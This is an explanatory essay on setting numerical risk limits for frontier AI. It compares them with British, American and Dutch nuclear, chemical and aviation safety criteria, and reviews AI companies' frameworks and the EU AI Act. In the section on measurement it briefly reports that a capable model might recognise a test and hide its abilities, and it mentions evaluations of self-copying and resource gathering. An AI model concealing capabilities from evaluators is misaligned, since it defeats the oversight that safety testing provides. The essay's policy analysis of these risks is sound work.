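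In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between the first two was greater, but he thought the difference between the last two was far greater. The surviving 1% could eventually rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years, so killing the last 1% could prevent nearly all of human history.

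This argument depends on treating the absence of future people as a loss. Some philosophers deny that it is one, because a person who never exists is not deprived of anything. The step from 99% to 100% would add about 80 million deaths today, which on their view is terrible but much less bad than the deaths of the first 99%. An intermediate view is that extinction would be worse than the deaths alone, even if unborn people count for nothing, because it would also destroy what living people care about, including their children, their cities and the work they hope others will continue.

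Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of extinction has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths if we count only people alive today, but 10 billion if we include the 10¹⁶ people who, by Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate, could still live on Earth. Häggström nonetheless thinks it impractical to bring future generations into arguments about AI, because the deaths of everyone alive are reason enough to act. That seems right if the probability of extinction is substantial, but if it is tiny, the case for precaution may depend almost entirely on counting people who don't yet exist.

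### When tiny probabilities take over

Some of Bostrom's other estimates include people who might live in distant galaxies or as computer simulations. These numbers are so large that even a one in 10³⁰ chance of extinction would mean trillions of expected deaths. Häggström notes that nobody who took such calculations literally could cross a street, because crossing has a tiny chance of setting off a global disaster.

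The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning to argue for belief in God, since any chance of an infinite reward seems to outweigh any finite loss. But this reasoning can let one far-fetched possibility outweigh everything people know. It can also support either side of the argument over AI, because if a tiny chance that AI destroys a vast future justifies any precaution, then any recklessness is justified by a tiny chance that AI secures that future.

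Regulators often avoid the problem by ignoring risks below some cutoff, known in law as *de minimis* risks. Stefánsson objects that many negligible risks can add up to a serious one. A regulator who approves a thousand chemicals because each one is safe enough may expose people to a dangerous mixture. The same could happen with a series of AI releases, so any cutoff should apply to their total risk.

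Another response is to refuse any added risk of extinction, however small, in return for an ordinary benefit such as a 0.1% rise in world output. That would be too strict, since people often risk their own lives for small benefits, as when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the person crossing the road risks only one life and has agreed to do so.

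The problem of tiny probabilities gives AI developers little help, because the levels of risk that many experts think plausible are not tiny. In the forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was roughly 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among forecasters with strong track records. Even the lower figure is not far below the taxi driver's 1%, and we can explain why passengers would refuse that ride without Pascal's reasoning about tiny chances of vast losses.

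### Is an unfamiliar risk worse?

The newness of a risk matters because people usually have less evidence about new things, and so face uncertainty instead of a known risk. It does not make a death worse. Stefánsson distinguishes degrees of ignorance. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike with good confidence. For a climate catastrophe, some economists say only that the chance is at least 10%. According to Stefánsson, people know only that AI could cause extinction, and experts would readily admit that their figures are guesses.

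In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described a choice that shows how people respond to unknown probabilities. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People bet on a colour and win a prize if they draw it. Most prefer to draw from the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they bet on.

No single set of probabilities can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. But the same person also prefers the known urn when betting on black, which suggests that black has less than a 50% chance too, and the two chances must add up to 100%. This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. Critics consider it irrational, while defenders see it as reasonable protection against an unfavourable mixture.

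Rheinberger and Treich report that in experiments on losses and unlikely events, people tend to prefer unknown odds to known ones, perhaps because the true chance might turn out to be almost nothing. The public may therefore not dislike ambiguity about AI catastrophe, so if caution about AI is justified, it must be for some other reason.

A better argument starts from the fact that developers are risking other people's lives. Suppose that releasing a system would bring a gain of 1 if all goes well and a loss of 100 if it causes a catastrophe, while waiting brings neither. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is between 0.1% and 5%. The expected value of release is then about +0.9 at 0.1% and −4 at 5%. Maxmin expected utility, a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected value, favours waiting, whose expected value is 0.

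Stefánsson suggests that this rule may be too cautious, and mentions the alternative of taking a weighted average of the highest and lowest values. In this example, a developer would still have to put more than 80% of the weight on the hopeful estimate before release looked better than not releasing. A company may reasonably be that optimistic with its own money, but such optimism is much harder to justify to people who would die if it were misplaced.

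The precautionary principle goes further, though its supporters disagree about what it requires. Under one precise version, if credible evidence shows that an activity could cause a catastrophe, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability, the activity may not go ahead until its proponents show that the probability is below a stated limit. Requiring credible evidence excludes merely imagined dangers. The burden of proof falls on the proponents, who usually know most about the activity and gain most from it.

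The main objection, which Sunstein has pressed for years, is that precaution can also harm people. Patients can die while a regulator waits for more evidence about a drug, and a country that closes its nuclear power stations may burn more coal. If AI is delayed, people could likewise die whom it would have saved. A principle that forbade every option that might lead to catastrophe would forbid both building advanced AI and doing without it, since a world without it might be less able to stop the next pandemic.

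The principle can meet this objection if it also applies to precautions. A delay would then be unacceptable if there were equally credible evidence that it could cause a catastrophe. There may be such evidence against a permanent ban on advanced AI, but it is harder to find against a delay of a few months for testing. A company can end a delay whenever it likes, but it can't undo an extinction or recall a model that anyone can download.

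The effect of even this version depends on where the limit is set. If the limit were a 1% chance of catastrophe, a developer might be able to show that a new model falls below it. If it were one in a million, probably no developer could show that with today's methods, and the principle would stop frontier development until those methods improved.

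## How do regulators set a tolerable level of risk, and what would it be for AI?

A precautionary rule for AI needs a limit on risk, and regulators of other dangerous technologies have had to choose such limits. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on an inquiry into a planned nuclear power station at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it thought tolerable. HSE published them in 1988, although many experts believed that most people could not understand such figures or would rather not see them. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) is the revised version of that publication, and its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extends the approach to other hazards.

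### Three regions of risk

HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, the regulator rules out an activity whatever its benefits, unless the operator can make it safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is so small that the regulator usually requires nothing more. In the tolerable region between them, an activity may go ahead if its operator keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

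Suppose 2,000 people live near a chemical plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it each year. A new valve would halve that risk, preventing an average of 0.2 deaths over 20 years. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the valve is worth £400,000. Because ALARP deliberately gives safety more weight than cost, the company would still have to install the valve if it cost £600,000, but not if it cost £40 million.

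For a member of the public, the tolerable region runs from a 1 in a million chance of death each year up to 1 in 10,000. HSE derived the upper figure from the risk in dangerous jobs, which was about 1 in 1,000 a year at the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It reasoned that the public should face at most a tenth of that from any one plant. That limit happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. The lower figure is roughly the chance of a fatal electric shock at home, a risk that does not make people change how they live.

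This is a milder form of Starr's method. HSE based its limit on the risks that people already ran and made it ten times stricter for the public, whereas Starr had claimed that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. The method has the same weakness, since a roofer may put up with a dangerous job only because the family needs the wages. HSE calls a risk "tolerable" if people will live with it for the sake of a benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it and will reduce it further when they can. An "acceptable" risk is one that people are prepared to take more or less as it is.

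The numerical limits do not determine every decision. HSE says the upper limit rarely matters in practice because most British industries are far safer than it requires. In the late 1990s domestic gas killed about one person in 1.5 million each year, which is below even the lower figure, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began to license adventure centres even though their safety record was good. HSE adopted a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, which is ten times stricter than the general limit, because an inquiry had called for it and builders could broadly achieve it. ONR, which now regulates Britain's nuclear sites, still uses the framework.

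### American reactors and airliners

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on numerical safety goals after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station and settled them in 1986, as its *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes. The main rule is that, for someone living within a mile of a reactor, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. A parallel rule limits the risk of fatal cancer for people within ten miles to 0.1% of their cancer risk from other causes. HSE put the general risk of fatal cancer in Britain at 1 in 300 a year, so the same rule would allow a risk of about 1 in 300,000 a year there.

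The NRC chose 0.1% because it was low enough that people near a reactor would have no special reason to worry. Many in the industry had argued for 1%. The agency's advisers had also estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant, nuclear power's main rival, killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours of electricity. They proposed that a nuclear plant should cause at most 10 delayed cancer deaths for the same output. In the final policy, the NRC left out these figures and said that nuclear power should be about as safe as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer. A regulator of frontier AI would find it hard to make a similar comparison, because no established technology does the same work with a known death toll.

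The NRC also left sabotage out of its 1983 goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. This would be a large omission for AI, where deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers.

In aviation, the limit is one in a billion per flight hour for each kind of failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European guidance document, derives this limit from past accident rates. Aircraft systems had caused about 10% of serious accidents, or one accident in 10 million flight hours, and new designs should do no worse. Checking a design against that figure would require analysing all its systems together, so *AMJ 25.1309* assumes, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives one in a billion for each.

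The International Federation of Airworthiness instead says that systems had caused four accidents in every 10 million hours, and that the authorities set a target of one to make flying safer. The two accounts reach the same one-in-a-billion figure from accident rates that differ fourfold, so the figure is less exact than it looks.

American officials began using such probabilities in 1982, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*. Aircraft were acquiring more systems whose failure could be fatal, and the officials did not want this to make accidents more likely. They meant the figures to support engineers' judgement, not to replace it. Under a separate rule, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable.

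The aviation figure can't simply be applied to AI, because the total risk it allows depends on the hours of exposure. A million copies of an AI system running day and night for a year would accumulate almost nine billion hours, so a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per hour would mean about nine catastrophes a year.

Regulators based all these limits on experience. HSE had figures for deaths at work and on the roads, the NRC had data on the ordinary risks of American life, and the aviation authorities had decades of crash data. No such record exists for the worst outcomes of AI, so anyone who wants a number has to extrapolate one from smaller disasters.

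### Limits on large accidents

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people an accident would kill at once. Regulators therefore plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. An F–N criterion is a limit on that graph, and the frequency it allows falls as N grows.

The British criterion comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a cluster of industrial installations stood close to people's homes. HSE studied the danger, the operators made improvements, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. HSE used this political precedent to set a general limit for a single major industrial site. The chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE reasoned that the risk ministers had accepted for one community was the most that any similar community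 should bear.

The basis for this criterion is somewhat uncertain. In 1992 HSE had described the Canvey risk as a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. Casualties may include the injured, so the two descriptions could be compatible, but if all 1,500 were deaths, the criterion would be 30 times more lenient. It is also not a strict prohibition, and later estimates put about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major-hazard sites above it.

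HSE gives only one point on the graph, so analysts need a slope to extend it into a line. With a slope of −1 (on a logarithmic scale), an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Expected deaths are then the same for accidents of every size, so large accidents get no extra weight beyond their death toll. The Dutch guideline for hazardous plants limits F to 10⁻³/N², a slope of −2, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. This is a form of catastrophe aversion, which Keeney proved can conflict with spreading risk equally.

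Regulators have disagreed about how much extra weight to give large accidents. In 1980 the NRC's advisers proposed a mild version, with a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths, where 1 would have meant no extra weight. The reactor company General Atomic offered two limit lines for cancer deaths and presented the choice between them as a matter of policy. At a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, one line allowed accidents that caused 100 deaths and the other allowed only 0.1.

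### Extending the limits to everyone

If we apply these rules to an event that kills all eight billion people alive, the British anchor with a slope of −1 gives:

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year

That is about one chance in 800 billion. The Dutch rule gives:

10⁻³/(8,000,000,000)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year

The individual limit alone gives a very different answer. If everyone would die in the same event, each person's yearly risk equals the yearly chance of extinction, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would permit a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year. That amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year and about a 1% chance of extinction over a century.

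The British and Dutch limits differ by a factor of about 80 billion at eight billion deaths, mostly because of their slopes. At 50 deaths, the Dutch limit is already 500 times stricter. From there to eight billion, the number of deaths grows by a factor of 160 million. The British limit is divided by that factor once, and the Dutch limit twice. This difference in slope hardly matters for a fire at a chemical works, but it becomes enormous when the limits are extended this far.

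The individual limit is so much looser because HSE wrote it for the neighbours of a single plant and was not considering a risk to all eight billion people. If 1,000 neighbours each face the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, the plant kills one of them every ten years on average.

There are good reasons to doubt that such low risk limits suit frontier AI. HSE warns that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, so it is a poor guide to the risk of human extinction. The criterion also covers a single site and its benefits, and it would be odd to apply the same limit to a global industry that might benefit most of the world.

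But the British line can be far too strict and still be informative. If we made it a million times more lenient, to allow for the good that AI might do, the limit would be about 1 in 800,000 a year. In the forecasting tournament described earlier, the forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 0.4% chance of causing human extinction this century. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, that is about 1 in 20,000 a year, or 40 times the relaxed limit. The AI experts' estimate of 3% is about 1 in 2,600 a year, which would exceed even the individual limit of 1 in 10,000.

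So no one should treat the exponent −12 or −23 as a serious target. The extrapolation does show that the individual limit, the most lenient of the three, is lenient only because it was designed for small groups. It also shows that the disagreement over catastrophe aversion matters less here than it seems, because current estimates are far above even the British line, which gives large accidents no extra weight.

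### Limits proposed for extinction itself

A few people have proposed limits specifically for extinction risk. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested 1 in 100 million a year. With eight billion people, that allows 80 expected deaths a year, and about a one in a million chance of extinction over a century. His limit is 10,000 times stricter than the British individual limit but about 8,000 times looser than the extended British F–N line.

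An older figure comes from the fear that the 1945 nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959 that Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the American bomb project, had told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The figure is contested. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, later insisted there had never been any such chance.

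Even if Buck reported Compton correctly, the figure of three in a million could only measure the physicists' remaining doubt about their own calculations. To be that confident, they would have needed to be almost sure that they had not made a mistake or overlooked a reaction. Häggström sees a parallel in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, and released it despite adding that the risks needed further research.

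Scott Aaronson, another computer scientist, gave the most permissive figure. In 2023 he coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of advanced AI, and his own was 2%. According to Häggström, Aaronson reasoned that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten to destroy it.

That reasoning justifies a 2% risk from AI only if the other threats pose a larger risk and AI would remove enough of it, or if AI's ordinary benefits make up the difference. If the other threats together had a 1% chance of causing extinction, AI could reduce the total by one percentage point at most, and a 2% risk from AI would make extinction more likely overall. Aaronson also treated the parameter as a matter of individual judgement, but a person's willingness to take a 2% risk gives them no authority to take it on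 behalf of someone who would accept only a one-in-a-million risk.

Häggström declines to name a figure, except that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below his own estimate of the present danger.

The table sets the limits side by side. The last column multiplies each chance by the eight billion people alive today.

| Limit | Chance of extinction allowed | Covers | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
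| Aaronson's Faust parameter | 2% | AI development as a whole | 160 million |
| British individual limit, used alone | 1 in 10,000 | One year | 800,000 |
| Figure attributed to Compton | 3 in a million | One nuclear test | 24,000 |
| Russell's proposal | 1 in 100 million | One year | 80 |
| British F–N anchor, slope −1 | About 1 in 800 billion | One year | 0.01 |
| Dutch F–N rule | About 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | One year | About 10⁻¹³ |

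### One release after another

Aaronson meant his 2% to cover AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure separately to GPT-5, GPT-6 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, because the risks would add up. If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ. The total chance of extinction is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35.

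Successive releases are not really independent. If one model is harmless, a slightly better one probably will be too, which makes the total risk smaller than the formula gives. But the models are also becoming more capable, so a good record with weaker ones is increasingly weak evidence about the next. Still, a limit on the risk per release does not limit the total risk unless somebody also restricts the number of releases. To keep the total for 35 releases at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

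Aviation authorities avoided the problem by first setting an accident rate for all systems together, then dividing it among 100 possible failures. The NRC's advisers likewise supported a rule that no single issue should use up more than about 10% of any numerical goal.

Britain tried something similar for nuclear power and found it harder. Any reactor in a national programme could have a considerable accident, so HSE looked at the combined risk from all of them. In 1988 it suggested that one such accident in 10,000 years, across all the modern reactors in a programme, would be just tolerable. By 1992 HSE had concluded that it could not say how many reactors the country should tolerate, because nobody knew how safe future designs would be and decisions on new stations would come one at a time, perhaps from competing companies. It instead set a limit for each plant, while still considering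 the total risk.

AI developers are in the same position, except that HSE could refuse to allow another reactor. A company that wants to keep its own models within a share of a global limit on risk cannot make its rivals stay within theirs. A cumulative limit therefore needs an authority that can see all the releases and block any of them.

### Can anyone apply a limit to a risk they cannot measure?

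Many people who accept all this still doubt that a numerical limit is useful, because nobody can tell whether a given AI system meets it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls present estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. It recommends that companies state how much risk they would accept, use that figure to help decide which AI capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and for now base their decisions mainly on whether a system has those capabilities. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) likewise expects estimates for rare or novel catastrophes to yield a very broad range and no clear line.

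Older industries had the same trouble. In 1990, after decades of reactor operation, the NRC decided that its risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It instead used its safety goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough, and adopted a working benchmark that was easier to estimate. Under that benchmark, the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core should be below 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. The NRC's advisers had also asked for strong containment, because earthquakes, sabotage and other complications made them doubt that anyone could demonstrate a much lower frequency with great confidence.

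HSE explicitly allowed for uncertainty in its risk estimates. Its engineers had calculated about a one-in-a-million chance per year of an uncontrolled release from a modern reactor. Because the calculation left out some kinds of human error and other factors, HSE assumed the true figure could be up to ten times higher. It was even stricter about software. In 1992 it held that nobody could justifiably claim that a safety program would fail less often than about once in every 10,000 times it had to act, so it required such a program to have a simpler, hard-wired backup. When engineers could not prove that a component was reliable enough, they designed the plant to depend less on it.

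Testing alone cannot show that AI risk is below a tolerable level. By a standard statistical rule, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about 300 million to be as confident that it is below 1 in 100 million. The trials would also have to resemble the real situation, and no laboratory can stage an attempt to take over the world. Häggström adds that a sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do, in which case even a perfect score would prove little.

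Levy and Perl (2026) are more hopeful in *Bounding the Black Box*. They observe that no major AI framework states an acceptable risk as a number, and propose that a public authority set one before anyone certifies a system. A statistical test would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate without access to its inner workings. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, the method came within 1% of the exact answer. But it measures how often small random disturbances cause errors, and Levy and Perl don't claim that it covers deliberate attacks. It therefore suits their case study, the braking system of a self-driving car, much better than a general-purpose model that a terrorist might try to misuse.

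The reply to the objection is that ignorance should count against whoever wants to take the risk. British law puts the duty to control a risk mainly on the person who creates it, and Häggström would likewise put the burden of proof on AI developers. Raman and colleagues also favour an affirmative approach to safety and ask for thresholds with a margin for error. Under such a rule, a wide range of estimates would not excuse a developer from meeting the limit. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and credible estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, the developer has not met it and must produce better evidence or a safer system.

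Putting the burden of proof on developers creates a problem, because they would then supply most of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds give developers an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A company that needs a figure below 1 in 10,000 to release its product can usually find assumptions that produce one. The burden of proof therefore means little unless somebody else decides whether the developer has met it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the thresholds. HSE went further in 1992, holding that the people who bear the risk should make the final judgement, with experts advising them.

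Regulators have occasionally refused an activity because no one could show how to control it. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, an industrial chemical that causes cancer, in 1967. It vaporises easily, and the authorities found no precaution they trusted to work in practice. That decision was easier than one about frontier AI would be, because manufacturers could use other substances instead.

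## What limits do AI companies and laws set now?

Regulators have put numerical limits on the risk from nuclear power stations and chemical plants, but no leading AI company has published such a limit for its models. The companies instead test for dangerous abilities and promise extra safeguards when a model acquires one. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to write these plans down and follow them.

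### Why companies use capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one where a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Testers can come fairly close to measuring that ability by giving the model tasks or watching novices use it. The chance of someone using the model to kill thousands of people is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on how many people want to do so and whether the police would catch them first.

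But a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the company is accepting, so Koessler and colleagues want companies to derive capability thresholds from a risk threshold. A company would first state the most risk it would accept, then map the steps by which a model could lead to harm. From these, it would work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down.

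Suppose a company decides that a model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. If its analysts expect 20 groups a year to try to use the model for this, the model crosses the capability threshold and needs safeguards once it raises each group's chance of success by more than 1 in 200,000. If a filter stopped 99% of these groups, the company could release a model that raised each remaining group's chance by up to 1 in 2,000.

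A company that works in this order must set its risk limit before it has a finished model to sell, when it has less reason to fit the limit to the product. Its engineers can also replace a safeguard with a better one without revisiting the limit.

But the figure of 20 groups is a guess. If the true number were 200, the company would exceed its limit tenfold without knowing it. Someone must also decide how much weight to give the model's benefits, the cost of safeguards and the uncertainty in the estimates. For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve.

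Companies have taken only half of this advice. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 of them promised to set thresholds at which they would consider severe risks intolerable, but they could define the thresholds by capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the 12 safety frameworks that companies had published since then. None set a limit that combined the severity of a harm with its probability.

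### Does any company say how much risk it accepts?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all describe the harms they want to prevent, with varying precision, but none gives a probability. The table draws on Anthropic's current policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, and Stelling and colleagues' account of Google DeepMind's framework and of the harm OpenAI wants to prevent.

| Company | Harm it wants to prevent | Probability it accepts | How it decides whether to go ahead |
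|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Existential threats, or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Not stated | It explains whether the benefits justify the risks |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated | Its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", undefined | Not stated | It reviews how well its safeguards work |

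OpenAI's definition gives a number of deaths but no frequency, and an F–N criterion needs both. For comparison, extending the British criterion for industrial sites to accidents that kill 1,000 or more people, with a slope of −1, gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year. It is impossible to tell from OpenAI's framework whether the company would accept a risk far above or far below that.

Anthropic's earlier policies promised more than its current one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels", but Anthropic never put a number on those levels. Stelling and colleagues point out that the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent ones. The original 2023 policy also committed Anthropic to pause if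 it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to keep risks below acceptable levels, arguing that if it paused while less careful rivals continued, the world might be less safe. It now publishes its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still promises that if it clearly leads its competitors in developing a model that can automate AI research, it will delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

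Anthropic also publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, in which it must explain whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. This is the clearest justification that any of the three companies offers for imposing a risk on the public. But Anthropic's chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether the assessment is good enough. The board and a separate trust must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway. Outside reviewers can publish criticism but have no veto. Their review is required only if the trust requests it, or if a model can automate AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

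OpenAI's leaders can likewise reject the advice of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level on its scale, for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the model's release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was already revising its framework in August and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. The monitoring is a substantial precaution, but without a risk limit nobody outside the company can judge whether it is enough.

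Google DeepMind gives the least information of the three. It explicitly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from AI systems pursuing their own goals, because it considered its thresholds in that area exploratory.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each company could score from 0%, for not mentioning a criterion, to 100%. Two researchers split the scoring and two others checked it. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

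The scores for setting a risk tolerance were even lower. Meta led with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Meta did well at describing outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. It earned only 10% for combining severity with probability, which it got for saying it hoped researchers would learn to quantify the risks. Nearly every company scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept.

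A company that sets its own limits can remove them. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. Its model Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft thresholds in cybersecurity tests.

These grades measure documents, so a careful company that publishes little could score below a reckless one that publishes a lot. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic's grade applies to its 2025 policy, which still contained the promise about acceptable levels. But documents are the right thing to grade for risk tolerance, because the people exposed to a risk can't object to a limit that a company keeps private.

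*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that when companies rely on capabilities alone, their thresholds mostly register that a harm is possible and often ignore the circumstances that make it likely. If laboratory equipment became cheap enough for any terrorist group to buy, the same model would become more dangerous but no closer to its threshold. The paper adds that safeguards are hard to justify when nobody has tied them to a particular way people could be harmed. It classes this as a conflict with established risk management, and mentions a proposal that panels including members of the public should help set the thresholds.

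### Safety cases and a ceiling on capability

In other dangerous industries, operators often have to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings complexities that are hard to foresee. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, use by the company's own staff, and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

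According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for AI usually rest on the argument that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe through cyberattacks, so it has to rely on safeguards and on the model's behaviour. If it showed that its monitoring catches 99% of attempted attacks, whether the risk is acceptable would depend on how many attempts there are and how much damage the missed ones would do, but also on how much risk is tolerable, which a safety case can't determine.

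On 30 November, two of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed evolving, industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity as a measure of progress, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed eight days earlier.

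Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures, which come from tests on private code that the company keeps out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, a perplexity of roughly 2.7 assuming a natural logarithm. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, a perplexity of roughly 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, companies would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

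Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December with two objections. Each company measures the loss on its own code, so their figures are not comparable. Companies could also stay under a limit on the first stage of training by doing more reinforcement learning afterwards, which Kaplan thought might be more dangerous. By Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit based on loss alone would have applied equally to both, although they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

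A shared test could solve the comparison problem, but the problem of later training is more basic. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how likely a catastrophe is at a given score. The plan therefore depends mostly on which safeguards count as sufficient and who decides. OpenAI named no outside body to check compliance, whereas Kaplan raised the idea of placing independent evaluators inside the companies. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if someone independent can stop a company from passing a limit, but fair if each company decides for itself whether to pass it.

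### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. A signatory must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based at least on what its models can do, and explain how it uses them to judge whether the risk is acceptable. It must allow a safety margin, and may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This goes further than most companies' own promises, but the company still proposes how much risk is acceptable. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

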